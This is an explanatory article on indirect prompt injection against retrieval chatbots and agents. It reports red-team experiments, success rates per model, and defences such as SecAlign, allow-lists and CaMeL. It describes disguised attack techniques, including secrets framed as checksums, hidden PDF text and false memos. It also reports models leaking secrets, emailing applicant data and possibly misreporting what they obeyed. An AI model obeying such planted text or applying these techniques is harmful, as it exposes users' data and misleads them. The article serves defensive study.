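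People have already tried this outside the laboratory. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the company found scripts on its platform containing text meant to mislead its AI-based detection. Cloudflare then tested seven models on 100 malicious or abusive scripts. According to Mitchell's *Cloudflare warns of AI code review prompt injection* (2026), the deception's success depended less on blunt manipulation than on the ratio of comments to code.

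### Bad evidence and an obedient model

A model that ignored every instruction in its passages would still repeat the kitchen shop's false returns policy, because a RAG system is useful only if its model relies on what it retrieves, at least when nothing indicates that the text is false. The model is then doing what its user requested, but using false information, whereas a model that follows an unmarked instruction does something its user never requested.

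The remedies are therefore closer to the checks made by a newspaper or an auditor than to a spam filter. One is to record each document's provenance, or where it came from. Raji proposes putting the source, date and author of each passage into the prompt, so that the model can weigh more than the documents' own rhetoric. The system must supply those details itself, because the model was fooled by a document that merely described itself as a message from the finance chief. A reader called hrmtst93837 pointed out that even an accurate record has limits, since an attacker can trick an employee into adding a false document under a genuine name.

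Corroboration means looking for support from a source the attacker doesn't control. In the forensic demonstration, the photographs were that source. In Thornton's experiment, it was a conventional program that scans code for known flaws. When Thornton gave the models the program's findings to verify, they detected 96.9% of the flaws and found 47% of those they had previously missed.

Counting documents is a weaker form of corroboration. In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues assume that an attacker has replaced k′ of the k retrieved documents, and offer a defence with provable guarantees. The simplest scheme of this general kind gets an answer from each document separately and chooses the most common one. The true answer can win seven to three if three of ten documents are false, but the attacker wins if the prompt holds one genuine summary and two false corrections. Several documents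 from one author should count as one vote, which again requires knowing who wrote them.

The most direct remedy is to control who can add text to the knowledge base. The summary on daily.dev recommends mapping every way text can enter it. The kitchen shop could then answer questions about returns only from a folder that two managers can edit, and use product reviews only for questions about customers' opinions of the kettles. A false review could still mislead someone about a kettle, but it could not affect answers about the returns period.

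Such controls also help with errors that nobody planted. An old returns policy that someone forgot to delete misleads the chatbot as much as a forged one. One Hacker News reader observed that any large organisation accumulates analyses that are outdated, were always wrong or contradict each other. Raji agreed that this gradual decay is a more common risk than planted documents.

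## Current products and models

Most experiments described so far used small models or models from 2024. The strongest models of late 2026 resist planted instructions much better. In recent tests by developers and security companies, attacks on these models succeeded in 0 to 10% of cases. But the tests mostly used harmful requests, such as stealing data or running a program. Current models may still follow a harmless request that looks like part of their task, as Claude and OpenAI's Codex did in a small experiment in November 2026.

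### Published success rates

Three published attack success rates for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, range from zero to 10.0%. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic's system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) gives a rate of zero for attacks on browser agents across 129 scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, an independent benchmark, gives a rate of 10.0%.

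A rate of zero doesn't prove that a model is immune. If none of n independent trials succeeds, the 95% confidence interval that Rahman and Kim use still reaches up to

upper limit = 3.84 / (n + 3.84),

which is 2.9% for 129 trials. The scenarios also cover only what the testers thought of. In a September change to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company warned about its alignment tests that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The same caution applies to injection tests.

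PromptArmor's figure is higher because its test conditions were harder. The company took professional tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of office work, and added payloads based on attacks its researchers found in the real world. It gave each case five attempts. The attackers' aims included data theft, ransomware and unauthorised changes to systems. PromptArmor looked for attacks that still work on leading models, so a typical planted instruction would probably succeed less often.

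| Model | Attack success | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 31.4% | ±6.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

The margins for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 overlap, so their order could be due to chance, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large for that. On these attacks, replacing Grok 4.5 with Gemini 4 Carbon would prevent 97% of the successes, whereas Protect AI's detector prevented little more than a third in the June experiment. The attacks differed, but for many operators, which model they use probably matters more than which filter they use. Kimi K3.1 Pro did worse than Kimi K3, so a newer version isn't always safer.

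Claude Opus 5.5 came out in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, without the extra safeguards the company uses in its products. Anthropic also found the model more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions, at least in some settings.

OpenAI's models resist direct prompt injections much more reliably than indirect ones. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections but 97.13% of indirect ones, which means that about 1 in 10,000 direct attacks succeeded, compared with 287 in 10,000 indirect attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier model. Instructions hidden in retrieved documents are indirect injections,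 so the 97.13% figure is more relevant to a RAG chatbot.

These tests mostly measure what an agent does after it encounters the payload in a web page, a file or a tool's output. They therefore correspond to the last factor in the calculation for a whole RAG pipeline and leave out filtering and retrieval.

### Repeated attempts

Attack success rates also depend on the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's results for that model, which dates from November 2025. The table compares these results with the rates expected if every attempt had the same independent chance of success.

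| Attempts | Expected | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The measured rate rises steeply but is well below the prediction at 100 attempts, likely because attacks succeed within a few tries in some scenarios and almost never in others.

This makes it hard to extrapolate a rate beyond the number of attempts tested. Opus 5's 2.0% after 15 attempts could mean that 2% of the scenarios are vulnerable and the rest are safe, in which case the rate would still be 2% after 1,000 attempts. It could also mean that every scenario has the same small chance of failing on each attempt, and the rate would then reach 74% after 1,000 attempts (1 − 0.98^(1000/15)).

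An attacker can easily make repeated attempts against a public chatbot like the kitchen shop's, and Rahman and Kim's effort curve showed how much those attempts can help.

### Added safeguards

Developers often add safeguards around a model, such as classifiers that check what it reads. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported results from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, broken down by type of agent. In one setting, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them, a reduction of just over a quarter.

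The improvement looks much larger in Anthropic's browser tests of the previous model, Opus 4.5. An adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each environment. The attacker's success rate was 8.0% against the model alone, 7.6% with the older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones.

Anthropic calculated these percentages by dividing the number of successful attacks by the number of attacks the model encountered. By this measure, an attacker who fails 99 times and then steals the data has a success rate of 1%. If the measure were instead whether any attempt succeeded, the same case would count as a breach. An operator who wants to know how likely a determined attacker is to get in needs the second measure.

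Meta publishes results for LlamaFirewall, a separate set of guardrails. According to VentureBeat, combining its Prompt Guard 2 classifier with a program that audits the agent's reasoning reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.75%. AgentDojo is a favourable test for Prompt Guard, which in Liu's comparison caught far more of AgentDojo's openly worded attacks than of BIPIA's less conspicuous ones. The tenfold reduction may therefore not hold for instructions without obvious wording.

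### ChatGPT and the disguised pages

Rahman and Kim tested unmarked instructions on ChatGPT, a product in everyday use. They gave it a made-up secret in a conversation, published their disguised pages on the web, and asked it to summarize them. Of the 48 trials, 20 used the checksum page, 20 used the page built around a lookalike subdomain, and eight used the configuration page and a new page that posed as an account-recovery procedure.

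ChatGPT revealed the secret in none of the 48 trials. Through the bare GPT-4o interface, the checksum and configuration pages had succeeded every time and the subdomain page 70% of the time.

The formula above gives an upper limit of 7.4% for 48 trials and 16% for the 20 trials with the checksum page alone. Even 16% is too far below 100% for chance to explain the difference between the product and the bare model.

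Rahman and Kim list five possible explanations:

- ChatGPT was running a different model.
- The browsing tool removed the instruction before the model received the page.
- A separate classifier detected the injection.
- ChatGPT's system prompt was stricter than the one in the laboratory.
- The product filtered its replies, which is an easy place to catch a secret.

All five would produce the same visible result, an ordinary summary without the secret. Finding the cause would require replacing the model or switching off one protection at a time and repeating the test, which only OpenAI can do.

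When given the account-recovery page, ChatGPT openly refused and told the user that the page contained only a placeholder. Rahman and Kim interpret this as evidence of a classifier checking the input. But the model could have read the page and written the same refusal without a classifier, and it made no such comment about the other three pages.

The comparison is also flawed because the 20 ChatGPT trials with the subdomain page couldn't succeed in the way the laboratory attack had. In the laboratory, the agent could send data to a web address, and the page made the attacker's address look trustworthy. The ChatGPT test had no connected tool for sending data and counted a leak only if the secret appeared in the reply.

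The result may not apply to a company's own RAG system. If a classifier or browsing filter protects ChatGPT, a company that connects its document store to the model alone may not get that protection. OpenAI could also change the product at any time, and outsiders would not know which part had mattered.

### A sixth problem in an algebra quiz

Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, tested whether hidden text could add to an assistant's work. Howard made two PDF versions of an algebra quiz that looked the same on the page, each with five problems, an ungraded example and an optional challenge. The second also contained invisible text that software could extract.

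The hidden text included a sixth problem, a quadratic equation in the style of the visible ones. It also included requests for any AI to identify its provider and version and to give a phrase from the film *The Shining*, along with a request involving a cryptographic signature. Two of the visible questions appeared in reverse order in the extracted text.

Howard gave each version of the quiz to Claude and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in a new session and asked for a complete worked answer sheet. Both assistants solved the five problems and the challenge in the ordinary quiz. They also correctly solved the sixth problem when given the altered quiz. Neither produced the film phrase or a signature, or visibly answered the question about its identity.

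The assistants had noticed the hidden text. Claude explained in its answer sheet that the extra problem was not on the printed page and that it had included the solution for completeness. Codex wrote that it treated embedded notes to an AI as content, not instructions, but it solved the problem anyway. A model's account of how it handles planted text therefore can't replace checking its output.

It is debatable whether this was a failure. The user had asked for a complete answer sheet, and a human tutor who found an extra problem might also have solved it and mentioned where it came from. The disclosure also let the user delete the unwanted answer. Howard objects that the document, not the user, enlarged the assignment. That matters more when nobody reads the output before another program acts on it, or when the extra work costs money.

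The experiment ran each version of the quiz only once per assistant, so it gives no failure rate, as Howard acknowledges. It also changed two things at once, because the sixth problem fitted the task and was written like the rest of the quiz, whereas the request for a model's identity was openly addressed to an AI. Presenting the equation as a note to AI readers and the film phrase as a quiz question could separate the two effects.

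### Six instructions on a page about bins

In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) describes testing mostly harmful requests by publishing a fake council page about bin collections. The page listed a £52 annual subscription and collection days for two parts of the district, and it contained six instructions for AI readers. Five were to write a file, run a command, create a task, email configuration files to an outside address or start another agent. The sixth was to tell Saxton that the subscription was free.

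Saxton placed each of the six instructions differently. Software that extracts a page's text dropped the one in an HTML comment and the one in an image description. The other four reached the model as ordinary text, although three were invisible to a human visitor. This matches Khodayari and colleagues' explanation of why plain text is the riskiest format.

Saxton then asked about the bins from a phone, through a run set up like a scheduled job, and through a research agent that could run commands, write files, create tasks and send email. Each time, the system gave the correct prices and days, listed the four instructions as untrusted text, and obeyed none of them. Saxton checked afterwards and found no new files, tasks, emails or agents. That check matters because an assistant could carry out an instruction and then report that it had ignored it.

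There were only three runs, so even if they were independent, the formula for zero successes would give an upper limit of 56% on the success rate. All three used the same page and set of wordings, and Saxton asked about that page directly, so they did not test retrieval. Saxton calls the refusal "a behaviour, not a control", expects the next page to use different wording, and relies on restrictions outside the model.

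### Requests that fit the task

The two tests seem to conflict, because assistants followed a hidden request in one and ignored every hidden request in the other. The kind of request may explain the difference.

| Planted text | Fits the user's task | Harmful | Followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extra algebra problem | Yes | No | By both assistants |
| A phrase from a film | No | No | No |
| A false price for the bins | Partly | Yes | No |
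| Actions such as running a command | No | Yes | No |

Both assistants left out the film phrase, so being harmless was not enough to get an instruction followed. The extra problem was harmless and was also the kind of work the user had requested. The false price was on topic, but it contradicted the price on the same page, and giving it would have required the assistant to mislead its user.

There are good reasons for a model to treat these requests differently. Some documents contain legitimate instructions for AI readers. Saxton found an instruction in a company's technical documentation for any AI to fetch an index file before continuing. A model that rejected every such instruction would sometimes do its job worse, but the user loses nothing when a model refuses to email private files to a stranger.

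An attacker can exploit this by making a harmful request fit the task, as Rahman and Kim did when they presented the secret as a checksum. The AI security company Alice tried something similar with a simulated assistant that summarises business deals. An outsider's cover memo, written as ordinary guidance, falsely claimed that the client had waived legal privilege, which normally keeps a lawyer's advice confidential. Seven of eight models then included the confidential analysis in their summaries.

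Alice's memo relied on a false claim, so a search for commands could easily miss it. The test used older models, of which Claude Opus 4.6 did best across all the scenarios, so it doesn't show how often the models of late 2026 would make the same mistake. It does show that a model's refusal of obvious theft is weak evidence that it would refuse a leak that looks like ordinary work.

An assistant that adds an extra algebra solution won't necessarily reveal a password. Reporting only the algebra result would therefore make the assistant seem easier to exploit than it is, but testing only for stolen passwords could miss an attacker's ability to change its answers.

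The kitchen shop's "teal" test has a similar weakness. The word is harmless but has no obvious purpose in an answer about returns, so the request resembles the film phrase more than the extra problem. A current model might ignore it and still follow a planted instruction to mention a paid warranty whenever it explains the returns policy. That instruction would fit the conversation and could cost customers money, and most filters would treat it as part of the policy.

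The shop would learn more by testing several kinds of request and reporting each success rate separately. If data theft never succeeded and requests to mention the warranty succeeded 80% of the time, an average of 40% would overstate the first risk and understate the second.

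## Defences that do not depend on wording

Some defences limit what the model can do if it follows a planted instruction, rather than trying to recognise the instruction. Rahman and Kim compared two of these with two defences meant to make the model ignore the instruction, using the eight pages from their framing experiment. Restricting the agent stopped every leak, while with the other two defences the agent still leaked in about a third of trials. But the restrictions guard against leaked secrets and unwanted actions, so they help much less with a chatbot like the kitchen shop's, where the harm is a wrong answer.

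### Five set-ups on one agent

The agent was Llama 3.1 8B, again with a tool for sending data to a web address.

| Set-up | How it works | Leaks |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | The page and the operator's instructions share one part of the prompt | 21.2% |
| Separate channel | The page goes into a part reserved for untrusted text | 38.8% |
| SecAlign | The page goes into a reserved part, and training has taught the model to ignore instructions there | 32.5% |
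| Planner and reader | One copy of the model chooses the tool call without seeing the page, and another reads the page without having the secret | 0% |
| Allow-list | Code blocks data going to any address that isn't on a list | 0% |

The same model leaked in 62.5% of trials in the earlier experiment, but that experiment used different agent software, so these rates can be compared only with each other.

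The separate channel and SecAlign did worse than no defence, but Rahman and Kim attribute the order of the top three rows to run-to-run noise, since each rate comes from a single run. Two identical runs on GPT-4o differed by eight percentage points, but the top three rows span 17.6 points, so noise may not explain the whole difference. None of the three rates was close to zero.

A separate channel labels text, but the model has to learn what the label means. Ye and colleagues used probes to show that a text's style can easily outweigh its tag. SecAlign is an attempt to train the model to treat text according to its label.

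### How SecAlign trains a model

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, build their training examples automatically from a public collection of instructions and answers:

1. They take an example with an instruction and some data to apply it to.
2. They add an instruction from another, randomly chosen example to the data.
3. They mark the answer to the original instruction as preferred and the answer to the planted one as rejected.
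4. They train the model to favour the preferred answer over the rejected one.

For a prompt x, a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, training reduces

loss = −ln σ(β [ln(π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)) − ln(π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x))]),

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability before training, σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 5 and lowers that of the rejected one by 25, the bracket equals 30 and the loss falls to 0.05. Earlier methods only rewarded the preferred answer, which left the rejected one more likely than it needed to be.

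In Chen and colleagues' own tests, SecAlign reduced the success of handwritten attacks to zero on five models. On Llama 3 8B, the strongest computer-optimised attack succeeded 8% of the time, down from 97%. To check that they had installed SecAlign properly, Rahman and Kim planted a stock override phrase with a request to print a certain word. The undefended model printed the word in all 20 trials, and the SecAlign model in none.

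About 90% of SecAlign's training examples contain a planted instruction with no marker, so the model probably didn't learn to resist only markers. It more likely learned to ignore a second task, because the planted instructions come from random examples and have nothing to do with the user's task. Rahman and Kim's pages instead present the leak as a detail of the user's task. They also point out that SecAlign's training covered text answers, not tool calls. Their control asked for printed text, so we can't tell from it which of the two differences mattered more.

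A successor, described in *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), places the training instructions at random positions instead of always at the end, and needs no extra computation after training. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which attackers who adapted to this version beat it 96% of the time.

### A broader rule in the prompt

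Rahman and Kim also tested a longer confidentiality policy in GPT-4o's prompt. It listed specific things the agent must not do with the token, such as signing, encoding or logging it, and ended the list with "in any form". With the original policy, the disguised pages succeeded in 31.9% of trials. With the longer one, GPT-4o leaked in none of 120 trials.

The researchers then kept the list but dropped the catch-all phrase, and the agent leaked in 39 of 80 trials, or 48.8%. So the list didn't protect the secret by itself, even though it named the kind of behaviour the pages asked for. (The higher rate doesn't prove that the list made things worse, because the runs differed in size and may have differed by chance.)

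Adding a phrase takes almost no effort, and an operator with a secret in the prompt should probably do it. But it still works only if the model interprets each new page as something the phrase covers. Rahman and Kim couldn't test this on new disguises, because the ones they wrote failed even against the original policy. The token in their experiment also had no legitimate use. A real agent often has to send a login token to one server and keep it from all others, and a blanket ban would stop it from doing its job.

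### Why the two zeros hold

The allow-list is a few lines of code that run after the model has chosen an action and before the tool carries it out. The code refuses any destination that is not on the list, however the page is worded. As Rahman and Kim point out, the result of zero leaks follows from the definition, because a leak in this experiment means that the secret reached an untrusted address, which the code prevents.

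A guard that reads the outgoing content, by contrast, depends on the form the secret takes. The researchers built one to recognise the secret in several disguised forms, but it failed against a form it wasn't written for.

Splitting the work between a planner and a reader keeps the secret separate from the attacker's text. The planner receives the user's request and writes the tool call, but never receives the page. The reader summarises the page, but has neither the secret nor any tools. A planted instruction can therefore spoil the summary, but it can't reach the component that chooses the action. The remaining risk is that the planner makes a mistake of its own. The paper reports the result on the overt attacks inconsistently, as no leaks in 100 trials in one place and one slip in 100 in another.

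Both guarantees depend on conditions outside the code. An allow-list fails if an approved destination passes data on, as one did in EchoLeak. It also blocks any legitimate destination missing from the list. Rahman and Kim didn't measure how often that would happen in real work.

They did measure how useful the agent remained with the split. In nine of ten runs with clean pages, the summary mentioned the page's key names and facts, which they report as 90% utility. With only ten runs, the true figure could be from about 60% to 98%. They also acknowledge that the task was easy for this design, because an agent can plan to summarise a page without knowing what it contains.

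### CaMeL and its cost on longer tasks

The split simplifies CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, building on a proposal by Willison. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes its parts. Suppose the owner of the kitchen shop asks an assistant to find the total on a supplier's latest invoice and email it to the accountant.

1. The planner sees only this request and writes a short program: fetch the invoice, get the total from the reader, email the total to the accountant.
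2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
3. The reader extracts the total from the invoice. It can't call tools or send anything back to the planner.
4. The interpreter stores the total with a tag that records where it came from.
5. Before the email goes out, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy, which might require the recipient's address to come from the owner.

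An instruction hidden in the invoice could change the total, but it couldn't add a second recipient. Rahman and Kim built the planner and reader but not the tags and policies.

The full design is very secure but often interferes with harmless tasks. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested it on 15 open-weight models using AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and banking tasks. Attacks succeeded in 20 of 13,935 trials, compared with 2,322 without a defence. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested more capable models on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks in which one agent delegates work to others. The table shows how many harmless tasks the agents completed in each study.

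| Model and tasks | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 open-weight models, AgentDojo | 59.4% | 24.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AgentDojo | 20.6% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, AssetOpsBench | 64.3% | 20.5% |
| Claude Fable 5, AssetOpsBench | 88.4% | 67.0% |
| GPT-5.5, AssetOpsBench | 87.5% | 82.1% |

Llama 3.1 8B kept 90% utility in Rahman and Kim's one-step task, but it lost nearly half of its successes on AgentDojo's longer tasks when run with CaMeL.

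Small models often fail to write the working program that CaMeL needs. In the worst case, IBM's Granite 4.2 8B, the program didn't run in 68% of trials. Retries also add to token use, and CaMeL used an average of 94,000 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 without a defence. Stronger models write better programs, so GPT-5.5's task completion rate fell by only about five percentage points. Narisetty and colleagues quote a similar drop from CaMeL's original tests with OpenAI's o3, which completed 77% of tasks instead of 84% and used almost three times as many tokens.

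The other main cause of failure is that the planner must commit to a plan before the agent has read the data, and better programming doesn't remove this problem. If an email mentions an attachment that the agent needs, an ordinary agent opens it, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already allowed for this. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that most defences can't support tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads. *ActGuard* (2026) reports an extreme case from AgentDyn, a benchmark with more tasks of this sort. CaMeL let no attack through but completed none of the tasks under attack, while the undefended agent completed 35%.

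Whether CaMeL's protection justifies the loss in completed tasks depends on the model. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' attack tests, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, and Fable 5 resisted all but 1.5%. For either model, adding CaMeL would have reduced the number of completed tasks while preventing few or no successful attacks. However, those attacks came from AgentDojo, whose openly worded instructions are the kind that strong models resist best. On harder cases generated for *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), CaMeL reduced attack success from 17.5% to 2.5%, but utility was only 27.5%. Another defence in the same comparison let 7.5% of the attacks through but kept utility at 90%, which many operators would prefer.

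The guarantee can also fail between agents that are each secure. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. The first agent fetched the records as untrusted data, and the second included a summary of them in its request to the third. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The researchers call this "boundary laundering". Their remedy sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and an interpreter enforces the separation. It stopped every attack in their tests, but somewhat further reduced the number of tasks completed.

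In CapLite, Xu and colleagues' own design, the model lists the actions it will take before it reads anything, instead of writing a program. Ordinary code then allows an action only if the recipient, amount or destination matches something in the user's request. No attack succeeded in the same 13,935 trials. The agents completed 28.1% of harmless tasks, slightly more than with CaMeL, and used less than a fifth as many tokens.

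### Closing the exits in ChatGPT

OpenAI restricts which web addresses ChatGPT opens. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) deals with the route that EchoLeak used, a web address with the stolen data inside it. A list of trusted websites isn't enough for a product that browses the open web. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, OpenAI instead lists individual addresses. ChatGPT freely opens any address that OpenAI's web crawler has already found, but treats an address that ChatGPT has just made up as unsafe. An address that was public before the conversation began is unlikely to contain the user's secrets.

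This restriction still blocks some legitimate requests. According to OpenAI, when information from the conversation would go to a third party, ChatGPT either shows it to the user and asks for confirmation or blocks the transfer and looks for another way to do the task. Asking for confirmation lets more legitimate requests through, but the protection then depends on the user noticing what is wrong.

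Lockdown Mode, an optional setting, goes further by limiting browsing to stored copies of pages and turning off agent mode, deep research and file downloads, among other features. OpenAI announced it in February 2026, and Willison (2026) noted its release to personal accounts in June. OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, recommends the setting for people who handle sensitive data, not for everyone. It also states that the setting doesn't keep injections out of what ChatGPT reads, and that an instruction hidden in an uploaded file could still "cause an incorrect answer".

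### When the harm is the answer itself

An allow-list lowers the last factor in the EchoLeak calculation, the chance that data gets out. The kitchen shop's calculation has no such factor. The shop's answers go only to the customer, who is meant to receive them, so an allow-list would have nothing to block.

The shop's chatbot also has no access to secrets or tools, so an allow-list would not stop a planted sentence from making it mention a paid warranty in every answer about returns.

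AgentDojo contains one attack of this type, in which a hotel or restaurant review contains an instruction to include a certain sentence in the agent's answer. Xu and colleagues left its 20 test cases out of their attack success rates because the attack involves no action, and they state that CapLite doesn't defend against it. In their published example, the agent repeated the planted sentence with no defence, with CapLite, and with each of two other defences that restrict actions.

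CaMeL didn't repeat it, because its planner never read the review. This suggests a way to partly protect a question-answering system. The shop's planner could ask the reader only for the number of days a customer has to return a kettle, then put that number into a fixed sentence. The reader couldn't pass on "teal" or the warranty as a number. But the false returns policy would still get through, because 10 and 30 are both valid answers, and only a check on where the document came from could tell them apart. The chatbot would also lose most of what makes a language model useful. If a customer asked whether a kettle with a scratched lid still counts as unused, the reader would have to write the answer in sentences, having read the planted text.

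A wrong answer can also cause the harm that a restriction on actions was meant to prevent. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a PDF containing an instruction to forward the file to an outside address. CaMeL can stop the agent from forwarding it, but the agent's summary might repeat the instruction to an employee, who has permission to send the file and may do so. The paper proposes checking every answer before anyone sees it. That check would have to recognise the instruction from its content, which would again be hard if the instruction were written as an ordinary part of the document.
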